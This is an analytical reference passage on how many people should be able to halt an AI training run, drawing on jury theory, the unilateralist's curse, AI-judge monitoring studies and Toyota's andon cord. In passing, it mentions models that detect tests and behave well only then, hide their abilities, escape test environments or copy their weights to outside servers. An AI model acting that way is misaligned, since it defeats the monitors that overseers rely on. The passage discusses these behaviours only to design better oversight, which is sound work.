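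A rule that counts every vote equally ignores differences in expertise. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2007), in *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees*, give the example of a committee with two members who are right two-thirds of the time and a third who is always right. A majority vote would be right eight times out of nine, while following the third member would be right every time. But a committee can weight its members' votes only if it knows who cast them, and Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich note that confidentiality may prevent this. A project that lets people raise alarms anonymously, perhaps to protect junior staff, loses some of its ability to tell a specialist's alarm from a novice's.

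Nitzan and Paroush assume that each expert is equally likely to be right whichever option is correct, but many people are more accurate in one case than in the other. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich mention a physician who relies on a test that diagnoses a condition too readily, and so catches most sick patients but misjudges many healthy ones. Engineers who raise the alarm only when they are nearly certain do the opposite, giving few false alarms but missing many dangers. How often a group should trust a few alarms depends heavily on which kind of people it contains.

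Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues (2019) study this case in *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems*, using examples such as animals deciding whether to flee a predator. They credit Ben-Yashar and Nitzan (1997), in *The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations*, with deriving the best threshold from both error rates, the prior probabilities and how harmful each error is. For large groups, Marshall and colleagues suggest that the share of members who must react before the group acts should be higher than the rate at which members raise false alarms and lower than the rate at which they detect real danger. The group then becomes more accurate as it grows, whether or not the danger is real.

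Suppose 20 people share the right to halt a project, and each detects a danger 40% of the time and raises a false alarm 5% of the time. Requiring a majority would almost never stop sound work, but it would miss 87% of dangers, because a real danger would alarm only eight of the 20 on average. Letting any one alarm stop the work would miss almost no dangers, but it would stop sound work 64% of the time. Requiring four alarms would reduce both error rates to 1.6%. That would work much better than the any-one rule, which project leaders might think they needed if they knew only that their staff were reluctant to raise alarms.

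A yes-or-no alarm also doesn't show how confident the person raising it is. *General representation of epistemically optimal procedures*, by Dietrich, extends the theory to groups whose members report probabilities, which removes the need to estimate each person's competence separately. Suppose a run has even prior odds of being dangerous and five people judge it from independent evidence. One puts the chance of danger at 99%, and the other four each put it at 30%. Multiplying their odds together gives a chance of danger of about 77%, so the project should stop even if stopping a safe run is as bad as continuing a dangerous one. If all five had only voted, there would be one vote to stop and four to continue, the same as in the example that required a loss ratio of 149. This calculation assumes that people's stated confidence is accurate, and an overconfident person could dominate the result.

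### Calm colleagues who have read the same report

The figure of 149 applies when the four calm colleagues' judgments are independent. If they all rely on one evaluation, a single misleading result could reassure all four, so their calm is weaker evidence of safety. With the correlation of 0.5 used earlier, the product of loss ratio and prior odds required to justify stopping falls from 149 to about 6.3 for one alarm, and from 5.3 to about 1.8 for two. Correlation therefore makes a lone alarm better grounds for stopping, even though it makes the any-one rule worse at catching dangers, as the earlier figures showed.

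Some holders are automated monitors, so this kind of dependence also matters among AI judges. Li and Hai (2026) measured it in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*. They had 28 language models approve or reject factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to questions, all with known correct verdicts, and collected 174,384 votes. Repeated samples from the same model had almost perfectly correlated errors, and a majority vote among three samples did hardly better than one sample. Openly available models from different families still had error correlations of about 0.6. A company that uses five copies of one model to monitor a training run therefore has close to a single holder, whichever k-of-n rule it applies.

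Li and Hai used half of the items to choose voting thresholds and the other half to test them, under several assumptions about the relative severity of the two errors. Majority voting had an average loss of 60.25 on their scale. Choosing the threshold to suit the severity of each error, while treating the models as independent, cut the loss to 52.50. Allowing for correlations between the models cut it further, to 50.77. Most of the benefit came from weighting the errors by severity, which a company can do without measuring any correlations, but the correlations still changed the chosen threshold in about 41% of cases. These were benchmark questions with one right answer, and a model that may be concealing its abilities is harder to judge.

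Their theory also implies that if judges err together more on bad cases than on good ones, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of quality than approval by eight judges out of nine. Deception by a model could produce that pattern, making the absence of any alarm slightly suspicious, because a model that behaved well whenever it detected a test would satisfy every judge who relied on the test.

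### When only one person can see the danger

On a large project, there are often dangers that some holders have no chance of noticing, although we have assumed otherwise so far. Someone who maintains the software that isolates a model from the internet may see a fault that nobody working on the training data could see, so the data team's lack of alarm is not evidence against it.

Suppose only one person on a team of 100 would be able to see a danger if there were one, and nobody knows beforehand who that is. That person reports a danger 90% of the time, and anyone who sees no danger raises a false alarm 0.1% of the time. A dangerous run then produces exactly one alarm in 82% of cases, and a sound run does so in 9%. A single alarm therefore multiplies the odds of danger by about nine, even though the other 99 people have raised no concern. It justifies a stop when the prior odds of danger,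 multiplied by the ratio of the loss from continuing a dangerous run to the loss from stopping a sound one, exceed about 0.11.

This result differs from the earlier model's because a colleague's silence is much weaker evidence of safety here. In the earlier model, each calm colleague divided the odds of danger by 5.3. In this one, one person's alarm multiplies the odds by ten if nobody knows what the others think, and still by about nine if all 99 others are known to be silent, because they would probably have been silent even if the work were dangerous.

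If one run in 100 is dangerous, a lone alarm on this team is enough to justify stopping when missing a dangerous run is at least about 11 times as bad as stopping a sound one. With five equally informed holders, the threshold was 14,800 times. The chance of danger after a lone alarm on this team is about 8%, so roughly 11 in 12 such stops would interrupt sound work.

Under the any-one rule, this team would wrongly stop 9.5% of sound runs and fail to stop 9.1% of dangerous ones. Requiring a second alarm would cut wrong stops to 0.5% but raise missed stops to 91%. A quorum works well when people share evidence, but here only one person has it, so a second alarm could come only from someone who raised a false alarm by coincidence.

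The theorem by Nitzan and Paroush does not cover this team, since a typical member is right 99.9% of the time when the run is sound and about 1% of the time when it is dangerous. The members' judgments are also not independent, because when one member can see the danger, the others cannot. Shapley and Grofman, in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*, and later writers have studied dependence between judges, but mostly where judges tend to agree. *Similarity of Information and Collective Action* (2024) is about how the diversity of a committee affects its best voting threshold. In its example of a committee voting on an interest-rate rise, a member who has evidence for the rise is less likely to be alone when colleagues have similar information. This suggests that when a team's members have similar information, a real danger should seldom lead only one of them to raise the alarm.

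The figure of 0.11 holds only if false alarms are very rare. If each of the 100 people raised a false alarm on 1% of sound runs, a sound run would produce one alarm on average, and a lone alarm would be as likely on a sound run as on a dangerous one. A lone alarm would therefore be no evidence of danger, and the any-one rule would stop 63% of sound runs. The same is true of a team of 1,000 with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. Giving every employee of a big company a halt right could therefore make a lone alarm worthless as evidence, even if only one employee could see the danger.

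The danger must also be visible to very few people. In the next table, the team still has 100 people and the false alarm rate is still 0.1%, but the number of people who can see the danger varies. Each person who can see it independently has a 90% chance of reporting it.

| People who could see the danger | Loss ratio × prior odds needed for one alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 3.7 |
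| 4 | 28 |
| 5 | 221 |

If three people could have seen a danger and only one raises an alarm, the evidence on balance favors safety, because two reliable people who should have seen the danger did not report it. The number of people who were in a position to see the danger matters much more here than the size of the team.

### Which model fits which alarm?

The shared model fits best when several people assess the same whole question. For example, three outside laboratories might each test whether a finished AI system can help someone make weapons. If one finds a dangerous ability and two with equally good tests do not, the two negative results should get nearly as much weight as the formula gives them. Reviewers who all read the same safety documentation also fit the shared model, though the correlated figures describe them better than the independent ones. For them, a rule requiring two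 or three alarms will usually beat the any-one rule, unless the loss ratio is very high.

OpenAI's monitors are close to the dispersed model. Each watches its own job, so if one detects that a model has reached the internet, the lack of alarms from monitors on a thousand other jobs is irrelevant. Requiring two monitors to agree would be useless unless the company assigned two to each job. A security engineer who finds an unfamiliar copy of a model's weights on a server is in much the same situation.

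People who use a model can also notice problems that its evaluators miss. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company gave limited internal access to a model built for long-running tasks and observed failures that its existing evaluations had not captured. It paused access, built new evaluations from what it had learned, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action and then restored limited access. The case shows that evaluators can be unworried because their tests do not cover the failures that occur in use. It does not show that one person's alarm would have been enough to stop the work, because OpenAI does not report how many users noticed the failures.

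Most alarms on a training run probably fall between the two models. Five engineers may share the evaluation results while each also watches one part of the system. In Hastings-Woodhouse's scheme, any of them could halt the run on either kind of evidence. An odd score on a test that all five have studied is poor grounds for one of them to stop the run, but an odd connection in a log that only one of them reads is much better grounds.

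The model that fits an alarm can also change. Once the engineer shows the log to four competent colleagues, they have the evidence too, and if they remain calm after studying it, their calm begins to count against the alarm. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich distinguish opinions based on factual knowledge, which people can communicate fairly easily, from those based on intuition. A log entry is easy to share, but it is hard to convey a sense, formed over months of working with an AI model, that its answers have become evasive. If colleagues have never worked with the AI that closely, their lack of alarm is little evidence against it. An alarm based on shareable facts justifies a short stop on one person's word, then a decision by several people. When an alarm rests on intuition, the project may have to decide how far to trust that person, which brings back the question of individual skill.

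## Should people with the power to halt discount their own alarm?

Where a project keeps the any-one rule, only the restraint of the person about to order a stop can prevent a wrong one. Bostrom and colleagues think people in that position should hold back more often than their own view of the work suggests. Under their *principle of conformity*, anyone who can act or block alone and who cares about the common good should become less likely to use that power, by just enough that the group would no longer act or block too often if everybody followed the principle.

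Bostrom and colleagues describe three ways to avoid the unilateralist's curse. People with the power to halt can share their evidence before anyone decides. If they can't talk, each can adjust their estimate of a halt's value to allow for what the others probably think. Or they can keep their own estimates and leave the decision to the group or to one of its members.

### Talking first, or deferring

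Talking before deciding works well in theory and in the laboratory. Gerardi and Yariv (2006), in *Deliberative Voting*, modelled a jury that deliberates before it votes, and showed that a wide range of voting rules then allow the same outcomes. Roughly, jurors who have pooled what they know can all vote for the verdict it supports, so the number of votes required matters little. Goeree and Yariv (2011), in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, tested groups under simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity. Without discussion, the three rules produced significantly different decisions. Discussion reduced the differences and improved the decisions under every rule. Five engineers who talk before anyone halts work may therefore stop it about as often when any one of them can do so as when a majority must agree.

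Bostrom and colleagues see limits to discussion among the people who hold the power to halt. Discussion takes time, and holders may not know who the other holders are. Sometimes the information is hazardous. For example, an engineer who has found a way for a model to escape its test environment may not want to circulate the details. People also go on disagreeing after a full briefing, and under the any-one rule, a holder who is still alarmed can halt the work.

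People can defer without changing their minds, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". To show that even an arbitrary rule can help, they describe a deliberately silly norm under which only the tallest person able to act may do so. If four engineers adopted this norm for halts, the group would be exactly as reliable as its tallest member, and would stop sound work far less often than if each engineer halted on their own estimate.

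A more sensible norm is to halt only if you believe most of the others with the power to halt would vote to do so. This requires no communication, but each person has to guess their colleagues' views, and people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them. Bostrom and colleagues still expect the norm to help, provided the most alarmed people realise they are unusually alarmed.

One advantage of deferring over adjusting one's own estimate is that someone who defers can still tell colleagues about the alarm. Adjusting can hide that information if people report only their adjusted estimates. Suppose five engineers are each alarmed, but each reflects that the others are probably calm and tells them only that the run is probably fine. The five could then reassure one another even though all of them were initially alarmed. Colleagues therefore need to hear each person's original estimate,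 even if the adjusted one is useful for deciding whether to halt.

### What the others' silence implies

A holder of the right to halt may think a run is dangerous without knowing what the other holders think. If one of the others is going to halt the run, it will stop whatever this holder does. This holder's choice affects the outcome only if all the others let the run continue, so the holder should ask how dangerous the run would look in that case. If the others are competent, have all examined the same question and have not halted the run, they probably saw less cause for alarm, and this holder's estimate is probably the most pessimistic in the group.

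Bidders who understand the winner's curse reason in the same way. They bid less than they think an item is worth, because winning would mean that everyone else valued it lower. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) briefly gives the reversed advice that when many people could each block a project, each should raise their estimate of its benefit.

Bostrom and colleagues calculate how large the adjustment should be in a simple case, where the values of initiatives and the errors in people's estimates are both normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1. One person deciding alone should go ahead whenever their estimate is above zero. With two people, each should go ahead only if their estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. For halting, the signs reverse, so two people who can each halt the work should do so only if they estimate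 its value below −0.54, and four only if they estimate it below −1.

The figures for halting in the rest of this section are this reference's own calculations unless the text names a source. Lowering the threshold from zero to −1 reduces the chance that four holders wrongly stop work worth +1 from 49.9% to 8.8%, but raises the chance that they fail to stop work worth −1 from 0.06% to 6.3%. The lower threshold is better if the two errors are equally bad, as they are in this model, and worse if a missed stop is ten times as bad as a wrong one.

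The calculation requires each holder to know how many others there are, how values and errors are distributed, that the errors are independent, and that everyone else is using the same threshold. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually manage it. Restraint also achieves little unless it is widespread. If only one of the four adopts the −1 threshold and the others halt on any estimate below zero, wrong stops fall only to 41.8%.

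### What happens if everyone discounts

The any-one rule directly matches a case in jury theory, in which a conviction must be unanimous. One vote to acquit blocks the conviction, just as one holder can stop a run. Acquitting a guilty defendant corresponds to a wrong stop, and convicting an innocent one corresponds to a missed stop.

Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, showed that requiring a unanimous verdict may fail to protect innocent defendants, which is its usual justification, if jurors think about when their votes matter. A juror who believes the defendant is innocent can change the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. Eleven votes to convict would look like strong evidence of guilt, so the juror may vote to convict too. When jurors reason like this, a unanimity rule can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals likely, and the chance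 of convicting an innocent person can rise with the size of the jury.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an online essay, applies this result to Bostrom and colleagues' example of scientists who could each publish a dangerous discovery. It points out that the curse arises only if people act on their own impressions without considering what the others' inaction implies. In one example, 15 people each have an impression that is right 75% of the time, and publishing wrongly is as bad as withholding wrongly. Someone who thinks publication would be good should then publish only about 15% of the time.

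The same reasoning applies when 15 people each have the right to halt a run that is equally likely to be sound or dangerous. If everyone halts when alarmed, an alarmed holder's choice matters only if the other 14 are calm. One alarm against 14 calm judgements puts the odds at about 1.6 million to one that the run is sound, so the holder should let it continue. But if every alarmed holder reasons this way, nobody ever halts. The others' inaction is then no evidence that the run is sound. The holder's own alarm is the only evidence, and it makes the run three times as likely to be dangerous as sound, so the holder should halt after all.

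Alarmed holders can escape the circle by halting only some of the time. At the right frequency, the silence of the other 14 is just enough evidence to offset one alarm, so an alarmed holder has no reason to prefer either choice. Game theorists call this a symmetric equilibrium because everyone follows the same strategy and nobody gains by departing from it. With equal losses, alarmed holders halt 14.5% of the time.

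| How the 15 holders act | Wrong stops | Missed stops |
|---|---|---|
| Each halts whenever alarmed | 98.7% | about 1 in a billion |
| Each halts on 15% of alarms (equilibrium, equal losses) | 43% | 18% |
| Each halts on 57% of alarms (equilibrium, missed stop 99 times worse) | 90% | 0.02% |
| Majority vote | 1.7% | 1.7% |

Discounting more than halves the wrong stops when losses are equal, but the group still does far worse than one that votes. It also does worse than a single holder acting alone, who would make each kind of error 25% of the time. Increasing the number of holders from three to 15 leaves wrong stops at about 43% and raises missed stops from 11% to 18%, an example of Feddersen and Pesendorfer's perverse effect of jury size.

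If a missed stop is 99 times worse than a wrong one, discounting hardly changes anything, because holders should still act on most of their alarms. They therefore still stop nine sound runs in ten. A majority vote would be even worse, because it misses too many dangers. Requiring alarms from six of 15 holders would cut wrong stops to 15% and keep missed stops at 0.08%. Individual restraint therefore can't replace a k-of-n rule, and it fails most clearly where the stakes are high enough for a project to want halt rights.

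### Strong alarms and weak ones

Bostrom and colleagues are much more optimistic than *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, which calls its rational agents "rather lousy". In their five-person simulation, people who use the best threshold do nearly as well as people who can communicate. The two models differ in whether people can tell a strong alarm from a weak one. In the threshold model they can, and they act only on the strong ones. In the essay, an impression is either good or bad, so someone who wants to act on 15% of alarms can only choose them at random.

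People with the power to halt work make far fewer mistakes if they can tell how far their estimate is from zero, rather than only whether it is above or below. Suppose 15 people can each halt work that is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, and their estimates of its value have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. If each person halts only when their estimate is below about −1.75, the group wrongly stops good work about 4% of the time and fails to stop bad work about 2% of the time. If they could tell only whether their estimates were above or below zero, these rates would be 32% and 11% in equilibrium.

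*Information Comparison of Order Statistics, with Applications to Auctions and Voting* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about juries in general. Under a unanimity rule, the verdict depends entirely on the most extreme signals, so whether a large jury gets it right depends on how informative those signals are. The paper argues that Feddersen and Pesendorfer therefore did not show that unanimity is defective in general.

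Whether people with the power to halt AI work should discount their own alarm depends on the kind of evidence. A log that shows a model copying its own weights to an outside server is strong evidence of a problem, because a sound run would hardly ever produce one. A startling score on a dangerous-capability test is less conclusive, because a broken test can produce a score as startling as one caused by a real danger. People who waited for the most alarming score before halting would therefore often be acting on the result of the worst test.

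### How people behave in jury experiments

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested whether people reason this way. The experiment varied the size of the jury (three or six), the number of votes needed to convict (a majority or all) and whether the jurors could deliberate. *Information Aggregation and Equilibrium Selection in Committees* (Ali, Goeree and colleagues, 2007) gives detailed figures for the juries that needed every vote to convict and whose members voted without seeing one another's votes. The 48 participants, at the California Institute of Technology, each sat on 15 such juries. The defendant was equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and each juror received a private signal that was right 70% of the time. Every juror earned 50 cents if the jury was right and 5 cents if it was wrong.

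In the table, an "alarmed" juror is one whose signal pointed to innocence, and holding back means voting to convict anyway. The rows where every juror follows their signal are this reference's calculations, and the other rows come from Ali and colleagues.

| Jury | Alarmed jurors who held back | Wrong stops (guilty acquitted) | Missed stops (innocent convicted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three, observed | 36% | 53% | 19% |
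| Three, equilibrium | 31% | 50% | 14% |
| Three, all follow their signals | 0% | 66% | 2.7% |
| Six, observed | 48% | 73% | 3% |
| Six, equilibrium | 65% | 48% | 19% |
| Six, all follow their signals | 0% | 88% | 0.07% |

Many participants discounted their own signals, and did so more in larger juries, as the theory predicts. But they didn't increase the discount enough. Juries of three behaved much as the equilibrium predicts, while juries of six blocked far too many convictions of the guilty. The results for juries of six come from only 60 jury decisions, so the exact rates are uncertain.

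Some of the excess came from simple mistakes. In juries of six, jurors whose signal pointed to guilt voted to acquit 10% of the time, though the theory gives them no reason to. One such vote blocks a conviction. At the observed voting rates, these mistakes alone would raise the expected share of guilty defendants acquitted from about 64% to about 78%. A halt right has the same weakness, since a holder who misreads a procedure can stop a run even when nobody is alarmed by it.

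Guarnaschelli and colleagues also found that juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, the opposite of what Feddersen and Pesendorfer predicted. So in practice, letting any one juror block a conviction still protected innocent defendants, partly because jurors discounted their own evidence less than a perfectly rational juror would.

Ali and colleagues repeated the experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, with committees whose members stayed together for the whole session. Keeping the committees together changed little, as 35% of alarmed members still held back in groups of three and 52% in groups of six. When members of six-person committees voted in turn and could see the earlier votes, acquittals of the guilty fell from 73% to 67%, but convictions of the innocent rose from 1% to 13%. Ali and colleagues suggest that later voters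 may have copied earlier ones. An engineer who watches several colleagues let a run continue may do the same, even if those colleagues were only following someone else.

People reasoned less well in later experiments. In *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory*, Esponda and Vespa (2014) had people vote alongside computers in a game where the best vote depends on when one's own vote is decisive. Between 50% and 80% of participants chose badly, depending on the feedback they received. They mostly failed to draw conclusions from an event they had to imagine, and did better once it had happened. The 2012 draft, *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction*, adds that neither experience nor hints corrected the mistake. In *Essays in Experimental Economics*, Ward found that many participants handled several variations on the jury game but largely failed at another.

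Businesses may be better at this discounting. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites a 2003 study by Hendricks and colleagues that found firms bidding quite rationally in US federal auctions. But a firm that bids year after year can learn the correct discount from feedback, which people with the power to halt mostly lack. Telling them what their colleagues think is more promising than asking them to imagine it.

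### Ellsberg and the case for acting alone

Bostrom and colleagues raise an objection to their own principle. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most others cleared to read them presumably thought a leak would do harm. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among those people and obeyed it, the papers would have stayed secret. Bostrom and colleagues concede more generally that much of what people now regard as progress began with individuals whose contemporaries disapproved.

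They reply that successful mavericks may be better remembered than failed ones. They add that the imagined vote could include people who were unable to act, many of whom might have voted for the leak. For AI, that would mean asking what the people exposed to a danger would want, as well as the engineers working on the run. This seems fair, but it makes the norm much harder to apply, because an engineer can guess a colleague's opinion of a test result far better than the public's.

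Their last reply is that the curse may have done good by offsetting pressures against acting alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another online essay, uses this concession to argue against the principle. It lists pressures that already hold people back, including the urge to conform, loyalty to friends, and punishments that range from prison to lost promotions, and argues that a general principle of conformity would add another. Its examples of people who did good by acting alone include Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom.

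This is weak historical evidence, because the author describes the search for examples as a cursory glance, and a list of famous successes can't show how often acting alone turns out well. One reader also commented that Ellsberg's case falls outside the theory, because many of the officials who kept quiet had taken part in what the papers revealed, so their silence was not an honest estimate of the common good.

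The point about existing pressures is stronger and applies directly to halting. Suppose the 15 holders in the earlier example already act on only 15% of their alarms, because they fear their managers or don't want to let the team down. With equal losses, that is the right amount of restraint. If they then learn about the curse and discount again by the same proportion, they will halt on about 2% of alarms and miss 79% of dangerous runs. A company therefore needs to know how often its staff already hold back before it advises them to be less ready to halt.

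In a reply to the 2016 paper, Armstrong accepts the theory and asks where it matters in practice. Institutions often limit the curse without anyone having to reason about it. A researcher whose software identifies a promising malaria drug should pass it on even if the software also flags possible side effects, since many later stages of testing exist to catch them. Entrepreneurs can pursue ideas that most people think worthless, because the bad ones will fail in the market.

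A halt right can fit this pattern. In Hastings-Woodhouse's scheme, an engineer's halt leads within hours to a report and a review, so the engineer is more like the drug researcher than a final decision-maker. Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) supports the comparison with a model of juries. If jurors can communicate, or if a divided jury leads to a mistrial, then under some conditions each juror does best to vote honestly on their own view, and unanimity outperforms every other rule. A halt that leads to a review is more like a mistrial than an acquittal, so people with the right to halt need to discount their own alarm less when the review is better.

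Armstrong thinks people should still worry about the curse where institutions offer little protection: small chances of extreme harm, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. He gives future AI as an example of all three. He was mainly concerned with people who might launch something harmful, and he advises them to be extra cautious. For people who can halt work, the same conditions make wrong stops more common, because estimates differ widely when there is little data about extreme risks. But they can also make it more dangerous to ignore a justified alarm, because there may be no later stage that would catch a dangerous run.

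### When nobody else has seen the evidence

All the arguments for discounting assume that the others' silence is informative. Ellsberg's colleagues had access to the same documents, so their judgement was at least relevant. But if only one security engineer has read a log, the others' silence is no evidence of safety. That engineer should weigh the log as a sole decision-maker would, allowing for how often such entries turn out to be harmless. Applying the threshold for four holders would suppress real warnings without any benefit.

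A holder often won't know whether anyone else has looked. Suppose one of the 15 holders is alarmed and at first thinks it equally likely that the other 14 have all judged the same matter independently or that none has. The holder then sees that nobody has halted. If the other 14 had looked and were ready to halt when alarmed, somebody would usually raise a false alarm even on a sound run, and all 14 would stay silent only 1.8% of the time. Their silence therefore suggests that they haven't looked, and it lowers the chance of danger only from 75% to 74.7%. Even a holder who began 90% sure that the others had looked should end at 72%.

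How much weight to give colleagues' silence depends on whether they are holding back. If each acts on only 15% of alarms, a person with the power to halt who was 90% sure of danger should lower that estimate to 57%. Halting is still the better choice if a needless halt and a missed danger would be equally bad. Silence would also be less surprising if the colleagues had all relied on the same reassuring report.

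People can wrongly believe that only they have seen a piece of evidence. If all 15 holders believed this about the same test result, each would act on their own signal and the rate of wrong stops would return to 98.7%. Asking who else has examined the evidence is more reliable than inferring from silence that no one has, so a holder should ask before deciding how far to discount the alarm, if the danger allows a few minutes' delay.

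## What happened in other fields where one person could stop the work?

Under the any-one rule, people acting in good faith can be expected to stop sound work too often. General Motors also expected too many stops, but from workers acting in bad faith. Its managers would not let assembly workers stop the line because they thought workers would do it all the time to get a free break, according to a passage from the radio programme *This American Life* quoted on the site inks. In 1984 NUMMI, a joint venture of GM and Toyota, began building cars in a closed GM plant in Fremont, California, and gave its workers a cord that could stop the line. About 85% of those workers had been GM employees at the same plant, where absenteeism was about 25%.

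The line mostly kept moving. Adler (1992), in *The ‘Learning Bureaucracy’*, quotes an estimate by Gary Convis, the vice president for manufacturing, of about 100 pulls a day on the final assembly line and about 30 minutes of stoppage per shift. That is roughly 6% of an eight-hour shift. Within two years, NUMMI was the most productive car assembly plant in the United States. The cord can't take all the credit, because NUMMI also had a no-layoff policy and let workers help design their own jobs. But letting hundreds of former GM workers stop the line clearly did not ruin the plant. (The calculations in this section are this reference's own unless the text names a source.)

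### Toyota's cord

NUMMI copied the cord from Toyota, which calls it the *andon* cord. According to Toyota's guide *Andon*, every worker may stop the line over a threat to quality. But most pulls don't stop it. Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can’t Stop the Whole Factory* (2026) describes the steps, drawing on a handbook by Liker and Meier. A pull sounds an alarm and turns on a yellow light. The line keeps moving to the next "fixed position", the end of one work cycle, which gives the team leader 5 to 30 seconds to arrive and help fix the problem. If they fix it in that time, a second pull cancels the stop. Otherwise the line halts at the fixed position, where nobody has to break off in the middle of a task.

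Even then, only one segment of the line stops. The next segment can keep working for up to about 10 minutes on a small buffer of unfinished cars.

These details explain how NUMMI could keep running despite so many pulls. If it ran two shifts, an hour of stoppage a day over 100 pulls averages 36 seconds per pull. At ten minutes per pull, the stoppages would have totaled 1,000 minutes a day, more than the 960 minutes in two eight-hour shifts.

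Toyota keeps the stops short by employing people to respond when a worker pulls the cord. Lean Blog (2012) describes a visit to a Toyota plant in Japan that had one team leader for every eight workers, where a leader usually arrived within seconds. The cord does little if nobody responds quickly. Lean Blog also describes hospitals that set up a "stop the line" procedure for patient safety but routed the calls to an email inbox, or to a phone that sometimes went to voicemail.

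Estimates of how often workers pull the cord vary widely. *The triumph of lean production* (Schifferes, 2007) reported 2,000 pulls a week at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky. *How Many Times Do You Pull the Andon Cord Each Day?* (Miller) gives 5,000 a day, a figure from the plant's own virtual tour, which is about 12 times as many over a five-day week. The two figures may cover different years or different parts of the plant. Neither separates justified pulls from mistaken ones, so they cannot show whether Toyota's workers stop the line more often than they would if they pooled their judgement. Workers also pull the cord when they run short of parts or fall behind, so many pulls aren't judgements about danger.

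The cord also suits work in which each person sees something different. Schifferes describes a Georgetown worker, Laura Wilshire, who pulled it because a seatbelt was badly fitted on the car in front of her. Workers at other stations could not see that seatbelt, so their not pulling the cord was no evidence that the seatbelt was fitted properly.

The closest matches in AI are OpenAI's single-job monitors and its August procedure, which gave staff half an hour to clear an alert. But a model that has reached the internet might do a great deal of harm in 30 minutes, whereas a loose seatbelt gets no worse in 30 seconds. Halting a whole training run is also like stopping an entire factory, because there is no buffer to keep the rest of the run going.

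### The cord that nobody pulled

While Georgetown's workers were pulling the cord 2,000 times a week, workers at Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled theirs twice a week. Schifferes attributes the difference to generations of mistrust between workers and managers. The number of defects is unlikely to have differed a thousandfold, so many Ford workers must have seen problems without pulling the cord.

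Ford had spent a couple of years working with former Toyota people to make the cord work, and had created team leader jobs to answer the pulls, Liker told Lean Blog. Then its finance department announced that it would compare Dearborn with a sister plant that had no team leaders, and that the jobs might disappear if their value wasn't proven. Liker thinks the approach would have worked with more time, but admits he can't prove it.

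Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) explains workers' silence about defects by what happens to them after each choice. Pulling the cord lights a lamp with the worker's station number on it and brings a supervisor over. A worker who lets a defect pass goes home at the usual time, and the harm appears later, somewhere else, and isn't attributed to anyone. A good supervisor can reverse this incentive by thanking people for pulling the cord, even when they do so by mistake.

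Managers can also make a stop cord less effective without removing it. Bob Silva, a team leader at NUMMI and a member of a dissenting union group, complained to Adler that supervisors had begun to immediately pull the cord again to restart the line, sometimes without asking what was wrong. Adler's later interviews suggest that this was temporary. But Convis had said that NUMMI measured its progress on quality partly by how much cord pulls and stoppage time fell. This measure would also improve if workers stopped reporting problems.

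There is little evidence from more recent years. For Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, “Keep the Line Running” Is Still the Message* (2026), Mark Graban read about sixty anonymous reviews by workers at three Ford plants and found several complaints that output came before quality. He calls the sample small and unsystematic. He also cites Stellantis as a large-scale example of failing to stop the line. In 2024 its chief executive, Carlos Tavares, said that too many of its US-built vehicles needed rework, and that a bad enough backlog could force a company to stop the main plant to clear it.

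An AI company that counts how often its staff halt work will face the same ambiguity as Ford. Two halts a year could mean that its runs are sound or that its engineers have learned to keep quiet.

### Stop-work authority in refineries and on building sites

In oil, chemicals and construction, many employers give workers *stop-work authority*, the right to halt a job they believe is unsafe. Who holds this authority varies. The American Petroleum Institute says every worker in the oil industry has it, though the United Steelworkers' *Bargaining for Stop Work Authority to Prevent Injuries and Save Lives* (2022) points out that the institute offers no evidence. Under a US federal rule on construction cranes, an operator with a safety concern can refuse a load until a qualified person has decided that it is safe. California's 2017 refinery rule lets the qualified operator in charge of a unit shut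 it down without asking refinery managers, while other employees and contractors can only recommend a shutdown. A rule like this lets only one person shut down each unit, which avoids the curse but relies on that operator to take other people's warnings seriously.

The clearest figures on how often people use stop-work authority come from a 2010 survey of more than 2,600 employees in 14 countries, two-thirds of them in oil and gas services (Drilling Contractor, 2011). Ragain, a consultant, reported in Drilling Contractor (2014) that some 97% of respondents said they had the authority to stop work, but employees intervened in only 39% of the unsafe acts they saw. The survey counted direct interventions of any kind (EHS Today, *A Study of Safety Intervention*). Speaking to a colleague about an unsafe act is much easier than shutting down a refinery unit, so people probably use the power to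 shut down work less than 39% of the time.

Suppose several people see the same danger and each independently has a 39% chance of acting on it. A single witness would fail to act 61% of the time. With three witnesses, the chance that at least one acts is 77%, and with five it is 92%. If the rule required two of three witnesses to act, the chance would fall to 34%. Where people are reluctant to speak, the any-one rule can therefore catch many dangers that a quorum would miss.

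The Steelworkers' guide lists reasons why workers are reluctant to stop work. Some fear dismissal, worry about the cost of a delay, or think the decision belongs to managers. Others have reported hazards before and seen nothing change, or have no written criteria for when to shut a machine down. As a union, the Steelworkers have an interest in stronger contracts, and they acknowledge that few studies have examined these programmes in the United States. *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, discussed below, adds that a stop-work policy can become a way to hold workers accountable after an accident for not using their authority to stop.

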